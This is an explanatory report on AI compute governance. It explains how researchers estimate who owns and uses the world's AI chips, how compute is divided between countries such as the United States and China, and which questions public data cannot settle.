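# Questions about AI compute governance that public data cannot answer

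## What are the questions, and what public data is there to answer them?

Compute governance is the attempt to steer artificial intelligence through the computing power, or "compute", that it needs. In practice, compute means AI chips, which are processors built for AI work in data centres. Companies buy them by the hundred thousand to train models, a long calculation in which a model learns from data, and to run the finished models for users. The United States restricts who may buy the best chips, and lawmakers have placed duties on developers whose training calculations pass a certain size. Whether either policy works depends on facts that chipmakers, cloud companies and AI developers mostly keep private.

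*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual case for governing AI through compute. AI development has three technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, which nobody can recall once it is published. Chips are physical objects, and large collections of them are hard to hide. One example in the paper is a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which draws more than 25 megawatts. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that is the source of much public knowledge about AI compute, estimates that a single Amazon campus had passed 600 megawatts by late 2025. Whoever holds a chip can also stop others from using it, and chips come in countable units with published specifications. Very few firms can make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces the large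 majority of the most advanced chips, on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

Export controls rely on the narrow supply chain for chips and on the holder's ability to refuse access to them. The US government began restricting sales of high-end AI chips to China in October 2022 and widened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it added a licence requirement for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had developed to comply with the earlier rules. Training-compute thresholds rely on compute being countable. A rule sets a number of operations, such as the 10^26 in a 2023 US executive order that President Trump later revoked, and a developer who uses more than that to train one model must report it or take other precautions.

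For export controls, the main factual questions are who owns the world's AI chips, who uses them, how they are divided among countries, how many have reached China, and how many of those were smuggled. Chinese developers can also rent chips located abroad, so how much they rent matters too. The underlying question is whether the controls have slowed Chinese AI at all. For thresholds, the questions are which models have crossed them and whether those are the models most likely to do harm.

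### Where the questions come from

Researchers have published several lists of open questions. Sastry and colleagues end their paper with an appendix of research directions. They ask how anyone could check a rival's statement about its compute when an inspector counting chips may also see other secrets. They ask which rules would drive activity into laxer countries, and suggest that finding black-market chips in smaller countries may matter. They also ask how far rising efficiency undermines compute governance. If developers need less compute each year for the same result, compute policy can delay a capability and influence who gets it early, but it can't keep the capability scarce permanently.

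*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists 101 example questions that are more technical. The questions about compute include which chip specifications matter for AI, whether a data-centre operator can recognise a large training run without looking at the customer's data, how to verify a chip's location, and how to map the supply chain well enough to catch smugglers. The paper also questions whether training compute is a good measure of risk, since a small model with well-targeted training can outperform a larger one.

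*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) has the longest list, with about 400 questions. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, and favour an international halt to frontier AI development. Readers who reject that aim can still use the list, which includes the question "Where is the compute?" Some questions are tagged GOV, meaning that people inside the US government are best placed to work on them. The tag covers how to enforce export controls and where the current ones fail, because officials can influence the policy and may see privileged information. It also covers tracking foreign data centres and chip production.

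The tag is a rough guide. The state of chip smuggling to China and the amount of compute that Chinese AI companies can get both appear a second time in the list, without a tag. Barnett and Scher evidently thought outsiders could make some progress on both.

### Units

"Compute" can mean capacity, the rate at which a stock of chips can work, or training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model. Export controls act on capacity, while thresholds refer to training compute. The two are related: a cluster's specifications show whether it could have trained a model of a given size, as Sastry and colleagues note, but not whether it did.

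Training compute is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. An H100 can perform at most 1,979 trillion FLOP per second, or about 1.7 × 10^20 a day, in 8-bit, a low-precision number format that AI developers now use widely. At this peak rate, a cluster of 20,000 H100s would reach 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. Real training runs fall well short of the peak, and at a third of it the cluster would take about 88 days.

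Computing capacity is commonly measured in H100-equivalents, or H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, an open database, calculates this by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. The unit makes it possible to add up different types of chips, but it is based on their specifications on paper, and two fleets with the same H100e can differ in how much useful work they do.

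Nearly every estimate in this field comes with a 90% interval, a range that the estimator thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, with an interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. Estimators usually produce this interval by giving each uncertain input a distribution of possible values, recalculating the estimate thousands of times with values drawn from those distributions, and keeping the middle 90% of results. Epoch AI uses 10,000 draws for its estimates of chip components.

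An interval of this kind covers only the uncertainties that the modeller thought to include. The group has two models of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2024. The one based on electrical power gives 384,000 H100e, with an interval from 276,000 to 485,000. The one based on OpenAI's cloud spending gives 506,000, which is outside that interval. The two models' ranges overlap, so the discrepancy is not serious, but it is a reason to treat the bounds of any single interval as approximate.

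### What outsiders have to work with

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* rightly describes public data on AI hardware as at times "fragmented and incomplete". Most estimates combine several kinds of source, each with its own gaps.

Company accounts are the most reliable public data. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI compute every quarter, and the total for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025 was $102.3 billion. It does not consistently break that revenue down by chip, so Epoch AI uses remarks from earnings calls to split it, then divides by prices from the press and analysts to estimate the number of chips. The result depends heavily on the price used. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, brought in about $126 billion, which equals 5 million chips at $25,000 each or 4.2 million at $30,000. The accounts also contain little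 about buyers. Nvidia has disclosed that four or five customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, but Epoch AI (2026) has to rely on analysts' estimates to split that half among companies such as Microsoft and Meta.

Researchers can check such sums against chipmakers' own statements, but they have to read them closely. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 6 million chips of the newer Blackwell generation through October 2025. He was counting dies, the pieces of silicon inside the package, and each Blackwell chip has two, so the comparable figure is 3 million. His figure also left out China, the country that export controls target. Epoch AI had estimated 2.54 million from its revenue model, about 15% lower, and has several possible explanations for the difference but hasn't settled on one.

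Some developers disclose their computing capacity in terms of electrical power. OpenAI put its capacity at 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. These figures help in estimating the number of chips, since engineers know roughly how much power each type draws. But OpenAI did not specify whether the figures cover only the computing equipment or whole facilities, including cooling. A whole facility can need 1.1 to 1.7 times as much power as its computing equipment. It is also unclear whether the total includes machines that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers.

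Satellite images and building permits depend less on what companies choose to disclose. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes using them to verify capacity and construction progress at 13 of the largest AI data centres in the United States. Epoch AI's older database of chip clusters relied mainly on public disclosures and media reports. For the new hub, it uses the images, permits and company documents to model each site's power, chip capacity and cost. Some of the best work of this kind is private. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the consultancy SemiAnalysis sells its data-centre model to companies.

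A photograph of a data centre's roof does not show who is using the building or which model is being trained there. Sastry and colleagues note that an operator could also put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, though they knew of no AI supercomputer hidden underground. Coverage is thinnest for China, where policy interest is greatest. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treated the Chinese figures in their chart of AI clusters' computing capacity by country as a lower bound, and they left China out of the chart of planned expansion for lack of information. Their data came from the research group Epoch AI, so the Federal Reserve's chart is not an independent check on Epoch's numbers.

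Customs records track goods across borders, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that the organization has used them to estimate national shares of AI compute. But their product categories are too broad to isolate AI chips. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses the customs code for processors and controllers as a proxy for AI chips and finds $304 billion of world imports in 2023. Nvidia's revenue from AI compute in roughly the same year was $38.9 billion, so most of the imports under that code must be something other than AI chips.

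The country of shipment can also be misleading. KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* reports that three American makers of chipmaking machines earned nearly $19 billion in China in fiscal 2025, far more than customs data by place of shipment implied, because they had moved part of their production to Southeast Asia.

Customs records don't reliably show diverted chips, so the evidence comes from court cases and journalism. An indictment can give detailed dates, routes and quantities, but only for a scheme that investigators have found. Press investigations cover more of the trade. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* cites 2024 reporting by the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and The Information that found widespread evidence of banned chips entering China, after a Washington think tank's analysis in late 2023 had suggested that volumes were still fairly low. Neither kind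 of source can simply be scaled up to estimate the total, because nobody knows what fraction of the smuggling is discovered.

The natural source for a model's training compute is the paper or report its developer publishes with it. If that gives the model's size and how much data it was trained on, outsiders can calculate the FLOP. Sastry and colleagues contrast OpenAI's publications on GPT-2 and GPT-4 and expect leading developers to disclose less over time. The 2023 GPT-4 report already omitted the model's size and training compute.

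All of these sources also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. At that pace, a count that was exact when it was made would be about 40% too low six months later.

### Four reasons a question stays open

Sometimes a company knows the answer but won't publish it. In its annual report for the year to January 2026, Nvidia wrote that "one AI research and deployment company" accounted for a "meaningful amount" of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI infers that this is OpenAI, which describes itself in those words. Nvidia knows the company's name and presumably the amount, and could have disclosed both in one more sentence.

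In other cases, nobody has collected the data. Reuel and colleagues wrote that there was no way to know the location or owner of a chip after export. Each holder knows where its own chips are, but no company or agency can reliably track chips from one holder to the next. Even if Nvidia were ordered to disclose its records, the data would still be missing until someone built a way to collect it.

Whether export controls have slowed Chinese AI is harder to answer, because it requires comparing China's AI industry with the one it would have had if chips had flowed freely, which nobody can observe. Some effects of the controls may even offset others. Barnett and Scher raise the possibility that scarcity spurs Chinese researchers to find better algorithms and pushes buyers towards Chinese chips. Even a complete register of every chip in China would cover only the actual industry, so the comparison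 would still be open to argument.

Some questions cannot be answered because their terms have no agreed meaning. Compute thresholds are set in FLOP, but a modern AI system is the product of several rounds of training and data preparation, and Reuel and colleagues find it unclear whether the auxiliary work belongs in the total. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^25 FLOP on the main training run and another 3 × 10^25 on generating and filtering the data for it. The model exceeds a threshold of 10^26 FLOP only if the data work counts. Even the developer's complete logs would not settle the question, because a lawmaker or regulator has to decide which work to include.

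More data can overcome secrecy and lack of measurement, but it can't supply a definition, and it can only narrow the room for argument about a counterfactual. Many practical questions involve more than one of these problems. US policy on exporting the H200, a successor to the H100, requires a showing that sales to China will not reduce the semiconductor capacity available to American customers. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* offers a way to test this by converting chip sales into the memory, packaging and silicon wafers they consume and comparing the result with world supply. Outsiders have to estimate that supply, so better disclosure would help. But the condition also depends on who would have received the same parts had the chips not gone to China, which no supplier's records show.

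## Which companies own the world's AI compute, and which use it?

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. These five American companies, known as hyperscalers, run very large fleets of data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, rent almost all the chips they use from cloud companies, including four of these five. A list of owners therefore leaves out some companies that can train a frontier model, and identifying who could cut off a developer's chips requires knowing which companies it rents from.

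Epoch AI has tried to identify both the owners and the users. It maintains three linked databases: Chip Sales counts the chips sold, Chip Owners divides them among buyers, and Chip Users estimates how much compute five large developers have available. Only some errors in one database carry over to the next.

### Counting the chips and finding their owners

The estimate starts by dividing Nvidia's revenue from AI compute by assumed chip prices, which are the weakest input. Reports put the price of an H100 anywhere from $20,000 to $40,000, and Epoch AI assumes an average of $25,000 to $32,000 for 2024. Most chips of the later Blackwell generation come in racks of 72, which cost $3.2 million to $3.5 million according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, or $44,000 to $49,000 per chip. But Nvidia books part of that money as networking revenue, and other firms assemble some of the racks, so Epoch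 AI assumes $33,000 to $42,000 for the GB200, a common Blackwell version. If an assumed price is 10% too high, the chip count comes out 9% too low for every buyer.

Epoch AI uses different methods for other chips. Google doesn't publish how many of its TPUs it has, so Epoch AI estimates what Google pays Broadcom, the firm that handles their production, and divides that by a modelled production cost per chip plus Broadcom's estimated margin. Amazon has disclosed a figure of 1.4 million for its Trainium2 chips. For Huawei, Epoch AI relies on outside analysts.

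Ownership is simple to assign for TPUs, which Epoch AI attributes entirely to Google, and for Trainium chips, which it attributes entirely to Amazon. Nvidia's chips are harder, partly because Nvidia attributes half of its data-centre revenue to its largest buyers but does not always count the same companies among them. For most of 2025 it called this group "large cloud service providers", which Epoch AI takes to exclude Meta, but for the quarter ending in January 2026 it used "hyperscalers", which includes Meta.

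To split that half, Epoch AI starts from estimates such as those of Bloomberg's analysts, who attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft, 9.3% to Meta, 7.5% to Amazon and 5.6% to Google. Those figures run only to January 2025. By Epoch AI's count, Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing capacity in 2025 as in 2024, so the analysts' figures don't cover the period when most of the compute was shipped.

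Epoch AI fills the gap by adjusting the old shares to fit other evidence. For example, it raised Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue from 11% to about 13%. At 11%, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending in 2025, which is hard to believe of a company whose AI spending was growing fast. Epoch AI puts Oracle's share at 7% to 8%, on thinner evidence. It also assumes that a company's share of revenue equals its share of chips, apart from a correction of 3% to 6% for the discounts that big buyers get.

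Google owns the most AI compute, about 5 million H100e or a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Nearly 4 million of that is TPU capacity, with a 90% interval from 3.1 to 4.5 million. Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world total, not counting smuggled chips. About a quarter of Nvidia's compute has no named owner in the data. Much of it probably belongs to "neoclouds", smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips.

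The 71% figure is more certain than the figure for any one of the five companies. Nvidia's own remarks limit how much the group can have bought, and overestimating Amazon's share while underestimating Google's by the same amount doesn't change the total. Some rankings are also more certain than they appear. Epoch AI points out that two owners' intervals can overlap merely because the total number of Nvidia chips is uncertain. A higher total would raise both owners' estimates without changing their order.

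### From owners to users

A chip that Nvidia has sold may still be in a warehouse or at a server factory. Epoch AI counts about 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million of them were running by then, and if it takes two quarters, about 12 million. The delay matters this much because sales are growing fast. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold per quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. There is little evidence on how long the delay is. The best comes from CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, which reported an installation time of about three months in early 2025 and "within weeks" by the end of the year.

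Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers compute for research, for training and for inference, which means running finished models for users. "Used" here means available to the developer, even if some chips are idle at times. The estimates for December 2025 come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026):

| Developer | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Main evidence |
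|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | OpenAI's disclosed electrical power |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's estimated fleet and an assumed share of it |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's estimated fleet and an assumed share of it |
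| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Company statements and satellite images |

The medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the compute in operation if installation takes one quarter. So these five developers probably accounted for less than half of the world's AI compute. Some of the rest ran recommendation systems and other companies' models.

Only the figures for DeepMind and Meta depend on the whole chain. Epoch AI calculates DeepMind's compute in three steps:

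1. Google owned about 4.98 million H100e, of which about 69% was running. That leaves 3.42 million.
2. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute serves Google Cloud, the division that sells computing to other businesses. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models took 35% of the cloud half and that DeepMind took 57% of the rest, which gives 46% overall.
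3. 46% of 3.42 million is about 1.58 million.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the guess about DeepMind's share of Google's compute. Epoch AI considers anything from 32% to 67% plausible, and that range alone moves the estimate from 1.1 million to 2.3 million. DeepMind would match OpenAI's median at a share of about 51%, but no public data shows whether its share was above or below that. SemiAnalysis attributes roughly 40% of Google's compute to DeepMind's training alone. Adding the compute that serves Gemini, DeepMind's main family of models, to consumers could push the share above half. But Google also needs AI chips for search, advertising, translation and maps. The finance chief's "half" is also ambiguous, since it could refer to money, electricity or operations per second.

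This is why nobody can rank OpenAI and DeepMind. If the two estimates are independent and each is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the published intervals imply only about a 60% chance that OpenAI had more compute. Overlapping intervals don't always rule out a ranking, though. Anthropic's interval also overlaps OpenAI's, but Epoch AI is still almost certain that Anthropic was well behind, partly because OpenAI had raised about 50% more money by then.

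Meta's range is the widest of the five in relative terms, for the same reason that DeepMind's is wide. Meta uses large AI models to choose the posts and advertisements that people see, and it does not publish how many chips this takes. It said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its "core business", but capital spending also covers things other than AI, so this sets no useful limit. Podcast guests put these models' share of Meta's chips at 50% to 60%. Epoch AI assigns Meta's AI lab 33% to 80% of the chips and calls its choice of range "vibe-sy".

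Errors in the early steps of the estimate affect the lab's total much less than uncertainty about its share of Meta's compute. If Nvidia's true prices were 10% lower than Epoch AI assumed, Meta would own about 200,000 more H100e and its lab would have about 80,000 more, an increase of 8%. Raising the lab's assumed share from 33% to 80% adds about 800,000.

The estimate for Anthropic relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. OpenAI had a stake in how the two companies compared. The memo puts Anthropic's power capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud compute that year. This could be because Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips than OpenAI paid for Nvidia's. Epoch AI's estimate of about 470,000 H100e at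 the Amazon campus in Indiana that serves Anthropic gives the memo's figure some support.

SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because nearly all its compute was in two sites near Memphis, Colossus 1 and 2, whose chip counts SpaceX has largely published. Epoch AI's documentation now gives a slightly higher median of 635,000 and an interval of 587,000 to 787,000. The model behind this estimate includes a one-in-three chance that part of a new cluster was already running at the end of December.

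### Converting OpenAI's gigawatts into chips

OpenAI's figure avoids most of the chain because it starts from the company's disclosed power. Epoch AI converts 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 into 103,000 H100e, 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 into 386,000, and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 into about 1.74 million. That implies about 1,940 watts per H100e in 2023, 1,550 in 2024 and 1,090 in 2025. Power rose 9.5-fold in two years, while estimated computing capacity rose 17-fold. The difference comes from assumptions about which chips OpenAI was using.

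The conversion requires a wattage for each type of chip. Epoch AI divides a server's power by the number of chips in it, then adds 14% for networking and other equipment. This gives 1,453 watts for an H100. A GB200 uses 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e, so it needs only 826 watts per H100e. A megawatt can therefore power 688 H100e of H100s or about 1,210 H100e of GB200s. The 2023 figure of 1,940 watts is higher than the H100's because Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI still had many A100s, the previous generation of chip.

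OpenAI has not published its mix of chips. Epoch AI assumes that each year's additions matched the mix Nvidia was selling to customers outside China about one quarter earlier. The estimate for 2025 depends heavily on this assumption, because OpenAI added 1.3 gigawatts that year while Nvidia was moving from one generation to the next. OpenAI would have ended the year with about 1.28 million H100e if all the new chips had been H100s, and 1.96 million if all had been GB200s. Neither extreme is realistic, but a large customer could easily have received new chips earlier or later than the average buyer.

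Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that OpenAI's gigawatt figures cover only computing equipment. If they cover whole facilities, Epoch AI's estimate would be up to about 30% lower.

CoreWeave has published both chip counts and power, which makes it possible to test the wattages. According to Epoch AI, the company added 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts in 2024, when it was buying almost only H100s and the similar H200s. That is 1,472 watts per chip, within about 1% of the figure in the OpenAI model. The match is worse for Blackwell chips. Epoch AI estimates that the Abilene campus in Texas, which Oracle runs for OpenAI, had 590 megawatts and about 510,000 H100e in March 2026, or 1,157 watts per H100e rather than 826. The power may have been ready before the chips were, in which case gigawatts overstate the computing capacity of any fleet that is growing quickly.

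Epoch AI's other model, based on OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion, gives 1.64 million H100e for the end of 2025, with an interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million. The two models' estimates agree, which is reassuring because the models share little apart from the unit.

### Owning, renting and controlling

A large fleet of AI chips can pass from one developer to a competitor without being moved or sold, as happened at Colossus 1. SpaceX owns the site, and its own lab used all of it until May 2026, when Anthropic agreed to rent the whole site, about 280,000 H100e, plus part of Colossus 2, for $1.25 billion a month. Google, the world's largest owner of AI compute, has also agreed to rent 110,000 of SpaceX's chips from October 2026.

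Companies that rent compute don't fully control it. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus for its planned stock-market listing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs". All three supply compute to Anthropic, invest in the company, buy its models and compete with it. Anthropic now plans to run more of its own capacity, but partners will secure the buildings and power and lease the compute to it.

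Cloud companies also run developers' models for their own customers, and Epoch AI treats two such arrangements differently. When Amazon or Google sells access to Anthropic's Claude models, Anthropic pays for the computing and records all the revenue, so Epoch AI counts this compute as Anthropic's. It was roughly 10% of Anthropic's total in 2025. Microsoft pays for the chips it uses to sell access to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI received only a fifth of the revenue in 2025. Epoch AI leaves this compute out of OpenAI's figure, though it could equal as much as 25% of OpenAI's own fleet. Counting it would raise the median estimate for OpenAI to nearly 2.2 million H100e and make OpenAI's lead over DeepMind look much clearer.

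Even ownership is loosely defined. Outside investors own part of Colossus 2, for example, but Epoch AI assigns the whole site to the AI company for simplicity. The legal owner or importer matters most for export controls, while a training-compute threshold applies to the company that runs the training job, which may be separated from the owner by three contracts.

### Research, training and serving users

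A developer with a million H100e could be training its next model, running thousands of small experiments or answering customers' questions. These uses look almost the same from outside, and a company can move many of its chips from one to another.

Reported spending suggests that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and development (R&D) and inference in 2025, and that R&D took a larger share in 2024. According to Epoch AI, most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, with most of it going to R&D and less than a third to serving customers.

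Both splits measure spending, which may not match chip-hours if a company uses cheaper chips for one purpose than for another. Neither gives a current figure for final training runs alone, the part most relevant to a threshold. DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI have published no comparable split, and Epoch AI's estimates are not broken down by purpose.

### What the 2026 filings contain

Two frontier developers disclosed their finances to stock-market investors in 2026, starting with SpaceX in May. Epoch AI found that SpaceX's filing gives the two Colossus sites a combined capacity of approximately "1.0 gigawatt of compute power" and includes chip counts for parts of them. The filing gives no capacity figure for the end of 2025, and it combines cloud rental with other infrastructure costs. Outsiders can still estimate SpaceXAI's compute more precisely than any other large developer's.

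Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on October 26. The compute figures that Forlini and Downing report from it are in dollars, not chips or gigawatts. Compute cost Anthropic $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) contrasts the company's small purchases of property and equipment in the first half of the year with leases it had signed but that had not yet begun. In a November 10 amendment, Anthropic reported $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

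Anthropic clearly rents compute on an enormous scale, but these numbers aren't enough to work out how many chips it has, again because the price is uncertain. Long-term contracts in August 2025 cost about $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e per hour. Google's deal with SpaceX works out at about $4.50, if the chips are Blackwells. At $1.30, Anthropic's bill for the second quarter would pay for nearly 2 million H100e running around the clock, and at $4.50 for about 570,000. Anthropic has both old and new contracts, so its average price must lie between the two, but a range of more than a factor of three is too wide to be of much use.

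Anthropic's compute spending has grown so quickly that the December 2025 estimates are already out of date. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with a reported $6.8 billion on cloud compute in all of 2025.

Google and Meta have been publicly traded for years, but their accounts are less useful because both report total capital spending without separating out AI chips. Google's closest figure is an expense line called "Alphabet-level activities", which was $16.8 billion in 2025. It consists mainly of shared AI research and includes salaries, legal costs and philanthropy. From this figure, Epoch AI infers very loosely that DeepMind had around a million H100 equivalents for research.

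CoreWeave shows what a company can disclose if it chooses. It listed its chip counts and megawatts in its 2025 prospectus and has updated the megawatts every quarter since. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave was running 781,000 H100e at the end of 2025, with an interval of 758,000 to 805,000. The interval is probably too narrow, since Epoch AI's own cross-check gives 734,000, but it is still far narrower than the range for any of the five developers.

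### The figures that would settle it

A few numbers, all of which the companies hold or could work out from their own records, would replace most of this modelling:

- **Sales and owners:** the number of chips of each model that Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom shipped each quarter, and the company that finally installed them. This would remove the price assumptions and the analysts' shares.
- **Use:** the number of chips of each model that a developer could use on a stated date, listed by owner, with chips that a cloud company runs for its own customers counted separately.
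- **DeepMind and Meta:** the share of the parent company's working chips that went to the lab and its models. To rank DeepMind against OpenAI, this share and OpenAI's chip counts would be enough.
- **Purpose:** chip-hours spent on final training runs, on other research and on serving users.

The counts have to be by chip model, because a total in H100e hides differences in how well chips do particular kinds of work. Newer chips are better at running AI agents than their peak speed suggests. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew almost twice as much that year as its 8-bit computing power, which rose 2.6-fold.

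## How is AI compute divided among countries?

A country's share of AI compute can mean the chips on its territory, the chips its companies own, the chips its developers use or the chips its laws reach. By territory, the United States has 72% and China about 10%, according to the most recent estimate. By ownership, five American hyperscalers have about 71% of the world's AI compute, including chips in their data centres abroad, and Chinese companies have just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips. The main public estimates do not measure compute by use or legal reach.

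The same compute can belong to different countries under these meanings. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that the French company Mistral probably trained Mistral Large on Leonardo, a public supercomputer in Italy. That compute belongs to Italy by location and to France by use. The chips came from Nvidia, so they were also subject to American export law.

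The same split between companies and territory exists across the AI industry. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, counted the positions that countries hold in the AI supply chain. Companies headquartered in Switzerland are linked to nine positions, but activity on Swiss soil accounts for only one. Companies headquartered in Vietnam are linked to one, while activity on Vietnamese soil accounts for four. Liu and Turobov add that neither kind of link by itself gives a government control. For compute, though, each link gives a government a different power. A government can send inspectors into a data centre on its soil, whoever owns it, and it can put pressure on the managers of a company headquartered in its country, wherever the company's data centres are.

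Legal reach is hard to express as a share because several countries' laws can apply to the same chip. Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre are subject to Malaysian law, and US export rules still apply if the owner wants to ship them to another country. National shares based on legal reach would therefore add up to more than 100%.

How much compute each country uses is hard to measure because Epoch AI estimates use for only five developers, all part of American companies. One of the five, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London. Chinese developers also rent chips abroad, which adds to China's share of compute by use but not by location or ownership.

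### The main estimates

Pilz and colleagues estimated each country's share from a dataset of known AI supercomputers, which they define as AI chips on one campus with at least 1% of the performance of the leading system of the time. Automated Google searches found more than 20,000 web pages, from which a language model extracted about 2,500 possible systems. The team checked these by hand, and two analysts who read Chinese searched for systems in China and Hong Kong. The team excluded planned systems, likely duplicates and doubtful cases, which left 470 systems for its comparison of countries. In March 2025, about 75% of these systems' total performance was in the United States and about 15% was in China. But the team estimates that the dataset contains only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity.

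Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz of Epoch AI introduced the Chip Imports explorer in October 2026. It combines customs records with data on domestic production, because customs records miss chips that China makes and installs at home. By this count, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips.

Firms in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, joining the finished silicon and its memory into one unit. This helps the method because most of the world's supply first appears in Taiwan's export records. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) explains this in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* and reports two more of the explorer's results. The United States took 78% of the compute added in the first half of 2026, and China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number. The article wrongly describes Epoch AI as part of the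 University of Washington, so its other details may also be unreliable.

The ownership figures are those of the previous section, from Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners*, and describe the end of 2025.

| Estimate | Date | What it divides | US | China | Why it differs from the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI supercomputer dataset | March 2025 | 16-bit performance of known systems, by location | About 75% | About 15% | Small, uneven sample; 16-bit figures raise China's share |
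| Chip Imports explorer, by compute | Since 2022 | Compute delivered, by final country | 72% | About 10% | Includes chips that China makes itself |
| Chip Imports explorer, by number | Since 2022 | AI chips delivered, by final country | Not reported | About 18% | A weak chip counts as much as a strong one |
| Chip Owners database | End of 2025 | Compute sold, by nationality of owner | At least 71% | Just over 5% | Leaves out smuggled chips; includes chips abroad |

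If China has 18% of the chips but those chips provide only 10% of the compute, its average chip has about half the capacity of the average chip elsewhere. 何 attributes this to export controls and China's reliance on weaker chip models. Counting chips alone would make China's share of compute look almost twice as large as it is.

Much of the gap between 15% and 10% may come from the choice of number format. Pilz and colleagues calculated their shares from 16-bit operations per second, and on that measure the American systems in the dataset have about five times the performance of the Chinese ones. The paper also gives totals in H100e, an 8-bit unit: 850,000 for the United States, 110,000 for China and 50,000 for the European Union. On this measure, the American total is nearly eight times the Chinese one. China's share of the three totals combined is 16% in 16-bit operations and 11% in H100e.

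The likely reason is that H100s run twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, while many Chinese systems are listed without a faster 8-bit speed. Either their chips lack a faster 8-bit mode or their owners published only a 16-bit figure. Epoch AI's other chip databases use the 8-bit unit, and if the Chip Imports explorer does too, the two estimates for China nearly match.

Smuggling explains part of the difference between 10% and 5%. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e to the chips that Chinese companies are known to own would raise their share to between 8% and 9%.

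SpaceX and CoreWeave together had about 7% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, which brings the share owned by American companies to roughly 78%, not counting smaller ones. That is more than the 72% located in the United States, which makes sense because American cloud companies also serve customers from data centres abroad. But the two figures differ so much in method and date that the difference between them can't be used as an estimate of America's overseas compute.

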